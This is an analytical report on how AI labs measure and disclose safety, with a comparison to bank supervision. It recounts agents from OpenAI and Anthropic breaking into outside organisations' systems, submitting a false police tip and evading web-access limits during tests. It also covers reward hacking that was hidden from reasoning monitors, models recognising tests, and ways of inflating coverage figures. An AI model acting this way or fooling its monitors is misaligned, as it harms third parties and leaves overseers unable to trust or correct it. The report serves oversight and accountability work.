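The second measurement is how well Anthropic can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its own systems. Anthropic reviews about 50 cases a week, but readers can't judge its oversight from that figure without knowing the size of the queue and the monitor's catch rate. The limit to Anthropic's own systems also matters because some of its models' most serious misbehaviour took place on a contractor's systems.

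The third is how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could therefore help enforce a coordinated slowdown. A lab has less room to dispute how many processors a project used than whether AI "led" it.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, describes its figures as a snapshot. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these metrics and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If it does, outsiders could check how the figures change over time. Neither lab has attached thresholds to its figures, so Anthropic would not be obliged to do anything if the 26% rose to 50%.

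### The dispute over a fourfold gain

Anthropic has published figures on how much AI speeds up its work. It reported in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as before. It also put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

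All three numbers could be right. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to build, and AI makes the coding eight times faster. The same work now takes 56% as long, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as productive. If coding had filled 90% of the week, the engineer would be about 4.7 times as productive. Research as a whole speeds up even less if it also has to wait for computing power.

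Anthropic estimates that doubling progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, while Redwood Research estimates about fivefold. METR's estimate doesn't settle their disagreement, because Anthropic may also have had more staff and computing power than a year earlier.

In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, one participant raised a more basic objection to the measures themselves, calling the share of work that AI does a "relatively useless" measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Engineers who can get code with almost no effort will ask for code they would never have written by hand, so their output rises much faster than its value. This objection applies equally to Anthropic's 26% and its eightfold increase in code. The participant preferred to ask how much faster staff would have to work without AI to match what they do with it, but saw problems with that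 too.

An outsider could still learn something from a consistent series of measurements. If Anthropic measured productivity the same way every quarter, a sudden jump would be worth investigating even if nobody agreed on what a fourfold gain meant. A single number from a company that also sells the model is much weaker evidence.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's technical report on its agents' attack on another company, and its summary in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show that OpenAI had several warnings. Someone who read in March that OpenAI monitored 99.9% of its coding traffic might reasonably have expected it to notice such an attack quickly.

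| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the significance did not reach those leading incident response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service failed late on 4 July, and another alert followed the next day | Staff took the service offline on 5 July, then resumed testing on 7 July |
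| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing, as it was unaware |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | Nothing yet |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could also read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI itself, including credentials from its cybersecurity monitoring tool. A lab that publishes figures from such a tool has to be sure its agents can't interfere with the tool.

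OpenAI's time to detection depends on what counts as detection. The alert on 19 July came eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face and nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access. But a colleague had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, and the security tool had flagged related activity on 27 June. If OpenAI had published the average time from an event to the first flag, it might have looked respectable. But the worst failure came afterwards, when people who had seen a warning let the test continue.

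The March figure did not help because the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these tests, and OpenAI had not claimed that they did. For the tests, OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to find out what the models could do without them. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A misbehaviour rate measured in the public product could therefore have been too low by a factor of 100 for the test environment.

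OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This supports extending monitoring to tests, but it is a generous estimate of how well the system would catch something new, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to recognise the types of behaviour in the attack while investigating it.

Afterwards, OpenAI required monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff who investigated the 27 June alert found that the activity was real, so under the new rule they would have been expected to pause the test if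 the alert had been classed as most severe. These rules are still attestations, but an auditor could check them against the logs of alerts and pauses.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it, so outsiders may have been first to expose that case too. The number of incidents a lab reports is therefore best read as a minimum.

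### Anthropic looks back through its tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, with the earliest case in April. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

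In each test, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment. Neither company knew, and staff at both had relied on a statement about the environment that nobody had checked. Anthropic later conceded that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have helped prevent the incidents.

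The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems belonged to a real company and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

Before July, Anthropic, like OpenAI, had written publicly about its monitoring mainly as it applied to coding agents. It described this monitoring in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April, and three days later corrected the document to say that its staged attacks had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The original wording could have led readers to overestimate the evidence, but it was specific enough to correct, which would be difficult with a claim that monitoring was "robust".

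*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic's monitoring work had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. No published metric covered these tests. The oversight measurement that Anthropic introduced in September may not include them either, because it covers actions on Anthropic's systems and these tests took place on Irregular's.

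Anthropic's search was also incomplete. The company examined 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents in six of them. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January, about seven months earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review.

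The wider search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. Finding all four known incidents is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a search that catches as few as 47% of such incidents, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

Misbehaviour rates can also vary widely between tests. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published another case it had found. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity challenge, and the model acted outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither this rate nor one in 23,500 is the rate at which Claude misbehaves in general, since each applies to a particular set of tasks and definition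 of misbehaviour.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has asked outside testers to verify that their environments are sealed before every test and to monitor runs as they happen. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, though the percentage of use covered would be more informative to an outsider.

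More monitoring will not help if people dismiss what it finds. Anthropic reports that during a month-long freeze in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults such as tasks a model could complete by cheating. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the July incidents.

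### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, and evaded limits on its own web access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and described the real-world impact as minimal.

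In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that the site had marked the tip as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay combines the time Anthropic took to find the event with the time it took to tell the people affected. An outsider would need the two figures separately to know whether the monitoring or the managers were at fault.

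In September, Anthropic said it had found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. The October disclosure was consistent with that statement, because Anthropic considered the new cases much less severe. But a reader in September could easily have concluded that nothing else had happened. A count of incidents at every level of severity would have made that misunderstanding less likely.

The October report is part of an effort to publish accounts of model behaviour more often than Anthropic does through system cards or its risk reports, which it issues every three to six months. The report gives examples grouped by type but no rate. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An automatic connection test could check this claim every day.

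## How measurements are gamed

The gaps in monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 appear to have been mistakes. But if customers, investors or regulators begin to reward labs for high coverage or few incidents, staff will have a reason to improve those figures in whichever way is easiest, which may not make the lab any safer.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", the wording quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). Charles Goodhart's original, narrower version, from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, was that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first and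 argues that some forms of it are unavoidable.

### Four ways a figure and its goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs no dishonesty at all. Every imperfect measure is partly noise, so anyone who picks out the highest scores also picks out the luckiest. Suppose that labs' true catch rates follow a bell curve with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Each lab estimates its own rate by planting flaws, with a typical error of 5 points. If one lab scores 90%, the best estimate of its true catch rate is

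70 + (90 − 70) × 10² / (10² + 5²) = 86%

An outsider who knows the size of the error can make this correction, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range no longer holds at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. At an AI lab, cutting the average time to close a monitor's flag from 60 minutes to 20 might mean the review team has become better organised. Cutting it to one minute probably means reviewers are closing flags without reading them.

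In the causal form, someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Careful reviewers tend to leave more comments on code and let fewer defects through, so comments are a reasonable sign of careful review. If managers require ten comments on every change, reviewers will leave more comments without being more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in training AI models. A program that predicts how people would rate an answer may learn to favour long answers, because informative answers tend to be longer. A model trained to score well with that program can then produce longer answers that are no better.

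Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A lab that paid staff a bonus for every defect they found in AI-written code might give them a reason to let agents write worse code.

These mechanisms can make a measure useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call these outcomes weak and strong Goodhart, and prove that which one occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. When the gap is usually small but occasionally enormous, the highest scores tend to come from cases where it is enormous, so pushing the score up can make the real outcome worse.

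### Effort moves to what is counted

A lab can report every figure honestly and still become less safe. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who divide their time between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer rewards a measured task, workers put less effort into the unmeasured ones, because time spent on those is time not spent earning the reward. If the unmeasured work is important enough, and workers would do some of it without a bonus, the employer may do best to pay a flat salary. In their best-known example, teachers paid by pupils' test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

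For a safety team, coverage is easy to measure, but investigating why a model behaves as it does is much harder to measure. In the earlier example of a lab with 99.9% coverage, raising the monitor's catch rate did far more good than covering the last 0.1%, but a team rewarded for coverage would work on that 0.1%.

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because progress in safety is harder to measure.

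One remedy is to pair metrics, so that neglecting one task shows up in a second figure. For example, a lab could always publish coverage together with the catch rate from planted flaws. But no pair covers everything, so it's also sensible not to attach large rewards to the available figures. Holmström and Milgrom suggested putting measurable and unmeasurable tasks in separate jobs. The engineers who extend coverage could then have a target for it without neglecting investigations, because other people would do those.

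### What a lab can do to its own figures

#### Changing the denominator

Suppose a lab's agents complete 1,000 runs and a monitor reads 970 of them, so coverage is 97%. If the lab then excludes 29 of the 30 unmonitored runs from the total, reported coverage rises to 970 out of 971, or 99.9%, even though the monitor has read no more runs.

A lab may have a reasonable-sounding explanation for each run it excludes, such as that the run was very short or was a trial on an engineer's own laptop. The exclusion is still suspect if the lab would have counted the same run had it been monitored. Selective exclusions are harder to hide if the lab publishes what it counts, how many runs it leaves out and why, and keeps to that definition from one period to the next. The definition will eventually have to change, because new kinds of agent will appear that the old one doesn't cover. When it changes, the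 lab can report figures under both definitions for a while. If monitoring coverage were 97% under the old definition and 99.9% under the new one, an outsider could see that the improvement came from the wording.

#### Regrading incidents

A lab might record 100 incidents in each of two quarters but classify 12 as severe in the first and 2 in the second. Either the incidents became milder or the lab graded them more leniently, and the total can't show which.

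People are most tempted to grade an alert too low when a high grade has consequences. OpenAI's new rule that staff should normally pause an activity after a most-severe alert is sensible, but it gives someone grading a borderline alert a reason to choose the next grade down. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI has done so.

Written examples of each grade would help. To test whether staff follow them, an outside assessor could draw incidents at random from the lower grades and regrade them without seeing the lab's decision. If 10 of the 98 non-severe incidents in the second quarter were really severe, a sample of 30 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

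#### Not looking

The easiest way for a lab to report fewer incidents is to search for them less. Suppose a lab reviews 10,000 runs in one quarter and finds 20 incidents, then reviews 2,000 in the next and finds 5. The count has fallen by 75%, but the rate has risen from 0.2% to 0.25% of the runs reviewed. The lower count is therefore not evidence that the lab became safer, although the rise in the rate is too small to show that it became less safe.

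Publishing the number of runs reviewed beside the number of incidents helps, but the lab could still choose to review the projects where it expects the fewest incidents. Choosing runs at random prevents this and also catches runs that the lab neglected unintentionally. Such neglect may be more common than deliberate avoidance, and it probably explains why Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests missed some runs.

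#### Moving activity out of scope

When a restriction or a metric covers only some activity, work can move to whatever it doesn't cover. OpenAI's data from August 2026 are the clearest example so far. In the week after the company restricted Astra, Astra-class computing fell 59.2% and other models' computing rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall by OpenAI's calculation.

Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing in the workloads OpenAI analysed. For every 1,000 processors in use at the start, Astra-class models went from about 255 to 104, while other models went from about 745 to 873. The total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the computing power as having "moved rather than stopped". An outsider who tracked only Astra-class computing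 would have seen a sharp slowdown even though the total barely changed.

The data, which OpenAI itself published, are evidence of displacement but not of an intention to get around the restriction. OpenAI called the pattern "consistent with substitution". The restriction concerned Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so moving researchers onto other models may have been a good result. OpenAI concluded more generally that computing power remains valuable under new controls and will be put to other uses.

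The remedy is again to publish two figures together, one for the restricted category and one for the total. Auditors also need to watch the category's boundary. OpenAI's new monitoring requirement, for example, covers only models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it monitors, though the amount varies by task. A project that needed 1,000 processors for its agents would need about 200 more for the monitor, and a team could avoid needing them by choosing a model just below the line. If the amount of work done on such models grew quickly after the rule took effect, an auditor would have good reason to ask why.

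#### Preparing for a known check

Window dressing means behaving well only at the moment of measurement, as some banks do at the end of each quarter. A live metric makes this harder because it has no single reporting date to prepare for. But labs still schedule tests of their reviewers and monitors, and staff who know the date can clear the backlog before the test.

Undisclosed checks make measurements harder to game, even when the rules are public. For example, a lab can publish exactly how it will score a planted flaw without telling anyone on the review team when the next one will arrive. Similarly, when an assessor samples records at random, the lab should know the sampling method in advance but not which records the assessor will draw.

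### When the measured system can respond

In the examples so far, people adjust a figure or adjust their work to suit it. An AI model can also change in response to a measure, and its developers may not notice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial Goodhart aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". It warned that its results might stop holding once models were powerful enough. But training can also make a measure lose its value without the model planning anything.

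#### Google's accidental penalty

Models in training sometimes find ways to score well on a task without doing what the developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. These shortcuts often appear explicitly in a model's written reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run used a small model and was not part of training any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

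| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions were evidence that the problem was not being solved, even though someone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that it was more than half solved. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start of training and at most 64% at the end.

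Training probably favoured attempts in which the model took a shortcut without writing about it, because shortcuts still earned reward and writing about them now reduced it. This explanation doesn't require the model to have wanted to hide anything. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, this is strong Goodhart, because the penalty also damaged the evidence that a monitor needs.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the other run. But the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, so the same mistake could have a larger or smaller effect on a frontier model.

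The remedy is to keep the metric out of training. Google cited the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Google DeepMind's safety team, argues that keeping reasoning relatively transparent for longer will make it easier to build monitors and investigate warning signs.

A metric can influence training even when a lab tries to keep it out. Google's penalty reached the reasoning by accident, so a lab's policy against such penalties does not prove that none exist. An auditor would need to inspect what the training software could read. Choosing which model to release can also create pressure on the metric. If a lab trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alerts, it has selected for few alerts even without a penalty. That version may be the best behaved of the ten or the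 hardest to monitor.

Researchers are only beginning to measure these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for calculating which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If the framework works on frontier models, a lab might be able to detect an accidental penalty from its effects.

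Models may also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, but the benchmark did not exist when Google released the model. Until it did, outsiders could not have known that this model's reasoning deserved less trust than other models' reasoning.

#### Models that recognise tests

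Volkswagen had to program its diesel cars to behave differently in emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also found that the model took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. That could be a real improvement, or the model could have recognised more of the simulations, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

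The same doubt applies to good news generally. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An outsider would see this fall in measured cheating whether the models really cheated less or had become better at recognising when someone was checking.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. A model that treats the scenario as a game may break rules that it would follow in real work, so the test would overstate the danger. Mistaking a real setting for a test can be worse, as when Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was not on the real internet.

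Undisclosed checks are less effective on models than on human reviewers, because a model can read a check's instructions and infer its purpose, which human reviewers can't do. A lab can build checks from real past tasks, so that they resemble ordinary work, and keep them out of its training data. It can also compare the results with a random sample of real activity. If a model took shortcuts in 1% of checks and 4% of sampled real tasks of similar difficulty, its developers would know not to rely on the 1% figure. The comparison still depends on detecting shortcuts in real work, where the true number is unknown because nobody planted them.

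### Vague wording and quiet revision

Labs can game attestations too, through the vague wording and unexplained revisions described earlier. Outsiders can detect both more easily than a changed denominator, because the evidence is public. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is labelled version 3.1 and dated 17 April, so a reader who saved version 3.0 can compare the two line by line. Metrics seldom come with a version number, and a lab could change what it counts and publish the new figure in the old format.

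Outsiders can also notice when a lab fails to publish something it promised, even without access to the lab's systems. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite having promised governments in Seoul and through a G7 code that it would report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. Google DeepMind replied that the model had been tested before release, but testing does not fulfill a promise to report publicly.

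Statements about motives are harder to check. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training for safety reasons, but its computing data can't show why it slowed down. Some commenters online suggested that other labs might give the same explanation to hide training runs that had gone badly.

An auditor with access to a lab's records can expose a misleading number more easily than a vague attestation. The auditor can recalculate coverage from the full list of runs, get 97% instead of 99.9%, and identify the 29 runs the lab left out, but no calculation can disprove a claim that monitoring was "appropriate". A measure that a model has learned to satisfy is harder still to expose. Even if every log from Google's training run had been complete and accurate, an auditor would have found the problem only by comparing the model's solutions with what it had written about them.

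## How bank supervisors use reported figures

Governments have collected figures from banks for more than a century, and some banks have found ways to make those figures look better than they should. Prudential supervision is government oversight of whether banks and insurers are financially sound, based on regular reports and examinations. In the United States, it combines metrics with an attestation. A bank calculates its figures using the government's definitions, and its officers and directors sign a statement that the figures are correct.

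### What a bank reports

Every insured American bank files a Call Report after each quarter. The report lists the bank's loans, deposits, capital and income, and most balances are as of the close of business on the quarter's last day. Banks generally have 30 days to file, and anyone can download most of the data.

The bank's chief financial officer declares that the report follows the official instructions and is true and correct to the best of their knowledge. Two or three directors, depending on the kind of bank, attest that they have examined it. These statements are much narrower than a lab's statement that it monitors its agents, because the signatories vouch for particular numbers and can't choose how those numbers are defined. For example, the instructions set how many days late a payment must be before the bank lists a loan as overdue.

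A bank that knowingly or recklessly files a false return faces a fine of up to $1 million, or 1% of its assets if that is less, for each day the return stays uncorrected. Inflation adjustments have since raised the dollar limit. Smaller fines can apply to honest mistakes, and an officer who falsifies a return to deceive supervisors can go to prison. A large bank that left such a return uncorrected for 30 days could therefore owe 30 times SB 53's maximum fine for one false statement about a framework.

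The definitions need constant upkeep. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates federal and state supervisors, sends bank chief executives a letter about the Call Report every quarter. Its *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report) for First Quarter 2026* (2026) announced no new data items, but the second-quarter letter announced two, to match a change in the capital rules.

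The largest banks also send the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, data every business day on their liquidity, which is their ability to pay out cash when people ask for it. The form, FR 2052a, breaks down a bank's cash, securities and debts by type, counterparty and due date. These reports are the closest thing in banking to a live operational metric, and supervisors keep them confidential. Publishing data that showed a bank running short of cash could start a run, in which depositors all try to withdraw at once.

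#### The liquidity coverage ratio

Supervisors turn some of this data into ratios with fixed minimums. The liquidity coverage ratio applies to the largest banks:

liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets / net cash outflows over 30 days of stress ≥ 100%

Liquid assets are those the bank can sell quickly without losing much, such as government bonds. Nobody knows how much cash would leave in a crisis, so the rule assumes a percentage for each kind of funding. It assumes that 3% of the most stable insured household deposits would leave within 30 days, and 40% of many companies' uninsured deposits.

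Suppose a bank has $100 billion in stable household deposits, $20 billion in uninsured company deposits and $12 billion in liquid assets. The assumed outflows are $3 billion and $8 billion. If the bank can count on $1 billion coming in, its net outflow is $10 billion and its ratio is 120%, so it passes. If the same $120 billion were split evenly between the two kinds of deposit, the net outflow would be $24.8 billion and the ratio 48%.

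The ratio is easy to calculate and compare, but regulators set the 40% in advance by judgement. If all $20 billion of company deposits left in two days, the bank with the passing score would run out of liquid assets.

### From figures to a rating, and from a rating to action

Between examinations, analysts compare each bank's returns with those of similar banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, has long used a statistical model based on Call Report data to estimate which banks an examiner would probably downgrade. Examiners visit each bank, usually every 12 to 18 months, to read loan files, question managers and check that the returns match the bank's books. Teams of examiners work at the largest banks all year.

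The examination ends in a rating called CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5, and rate the bank as a whole on the same scale by judgement rather than by averaging the components. The FFIEC (2026) reviewed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that the management rating had influenced the overall rating most. Supervisors tell the bank's directors and senior managers the ratings but don't publish them.

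The FFIEC cites a 2025 study by Correia and colleagues in which supervisors' ratings were more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. This is some of the best evidence in any industry that people who can inspect a company learn things that aren't in its returns.

Capital, roughly the shareholders' money, is the other main trigger for action. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Congress created a system called prompt corrective action in 1991, after supervisors had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open. The system requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls. The table shows two of the ratios it uses. In risk-weighted assets, a risky loan counts in full and a safe bond counts for little or nothing.

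| Category | Total capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, share of average assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 5% | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital and limit its growth |
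| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Supervisors must go further, for example by requiring a sale of shares |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | Supervisors must normally appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

Regulators still adjust the rules around these bands. The FDIC's *Supplemental Instructions* (2026) cover a change in leverage standards for the largest banks that took effect on 1 April 2026, and the FFIEC's *Supplemental Instructions* (2026) cover a change in those standards for community banks, effective 1 July.

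The capital bands limit how long supervisors can postpone a decision. A bank whose capital ratio falls from 8.1% to 7.9% must produce a plan, whatever its managers or examiners think of its prospects. But the bands don't trigger any action if the ratio leaves out the risk that is about to make the bank fail.

### How banks have gamed their figures

Lehman Brothers is the best-known case of window dressing. It was an investment bank, so it reported to securities regulators and did not file a Call Report. Like its rivals, it borrowed through repos, in which a firm sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the firm's balance sheet. In deals it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and used the extra margin to classify the deals as sales.

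Lehman used the cash to pay down other debts just before the quarter ended, which made the company look smaller and less indebted. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed again and bought the securities back. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, reported in 2010 that these deals had removed about $39 billion from the balance sheet at the end of 2007 and about $50 billion by the middle of 2008. Lehman then reported net assets of 12.1 times its equity. Without the Repo 105 deals, the multiple would have been 13.9.

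Lehman needed a legal opinion that the deals were true sales. Valukas found that Lehman could not get one from an American law firm, so it relied on an English firm and ran the deals through London. Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, later paid $10 million to settle a lawsuit by New York's Attorney General. Nobody at Lehman went to prison over Repo 105, although its executives had signed the accounts. Liability for false figures deters less when a company can find a legal theory under which the figures are true.

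Averages are much harder to manipulate than figures for a single day. If a firm removes $50 billion for the last nine days of a 90-day quarter, the quarter-end figure falls by $50 billion but the daily average falls by only $5 billion. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), Benjamin Munyan tested whether this affects behaviour, using confidential daily data on a large part of the American repo market. Foreign banks, many of which reported their leverage as of the last day of the quarter, withdrew an average of $170 billion at each quarter-end, about 10% of the whole market. American banks, whose leverage ratio used average assets, did not show the same pattern. Both groups faced the same market on the same dates, so the difference in reporting is a convincing explanation.

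The same thing happens at the end of the year. The world's most systemically important banks must hold extra capital, and regulators have set the amount using a score based partly on year-end figures. In the United States, this surcharge has risen in steps of half a percentage point, so each step requires a bank with $1.5 trillion in risk-weighted assets to hold another $7.5 billion in capital. The Federal Reserve economists Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) found that American banks subject to the surcharge cut back in the fourth quarter, mainly on derivatives that count towards the score. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) found a similar year-end dip among European banks. In 2023, the Federal Reserve proposed using averages for more of the score's inputs.

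#### When banks estimate their own risk

A bank has even more freedom when the figure comes from its own model. Large banks have reported a daily "value at risk", an estimate of the loss that their trading should exceed on only 1% of days, or about two or three trading days a year. A lower estimate reduces the capital that the bank must hold, but the bank faces a penalty if its losses exceed the estimate too often.

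Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), counted these failures at large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. A bank whose equity fell by one standard deviation had about 1.3 more failures in the following quarter. Failures were also more frequent when the penalty rules gave banks a stronger incentive to underreport risk, which bad luck would not explain. The link to equity alone would not prove gaming, because volatile markets could produce failures at any bank.

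From 2007, some German banks could use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against business loans. They moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig could compare loans under both systems at the same bank. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* reports that banks gave lower risk estimates for the loans they had moved, but more of those loans defaulted. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew the risk was higher than they reported.

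Researchers could catch both kinds of under-reporting because they could eventually compare the estimates with actual losses. Trading losses show up the next day, and bad loans within a few years. A lab that overestimates its monitor's catch rate may never find out, because correcting the estimate requires knowing about the events the monitor missed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) is a useful test of the whole system because it failed even though supervisors had good figures. It took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them, and it roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-dated bonds. The borrowers were almost certain to repay, but the bonds lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022.

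By the end of that year, the bonds that SVB planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than they had cost. Its parent company had about $16 billion in equity. Accounting rules let SVB leave the loss out of its capital as long as it didn't sell the bonds. But the Call Report gives both the cost and the market value of such bonds, so anyone could have calculated the loss.

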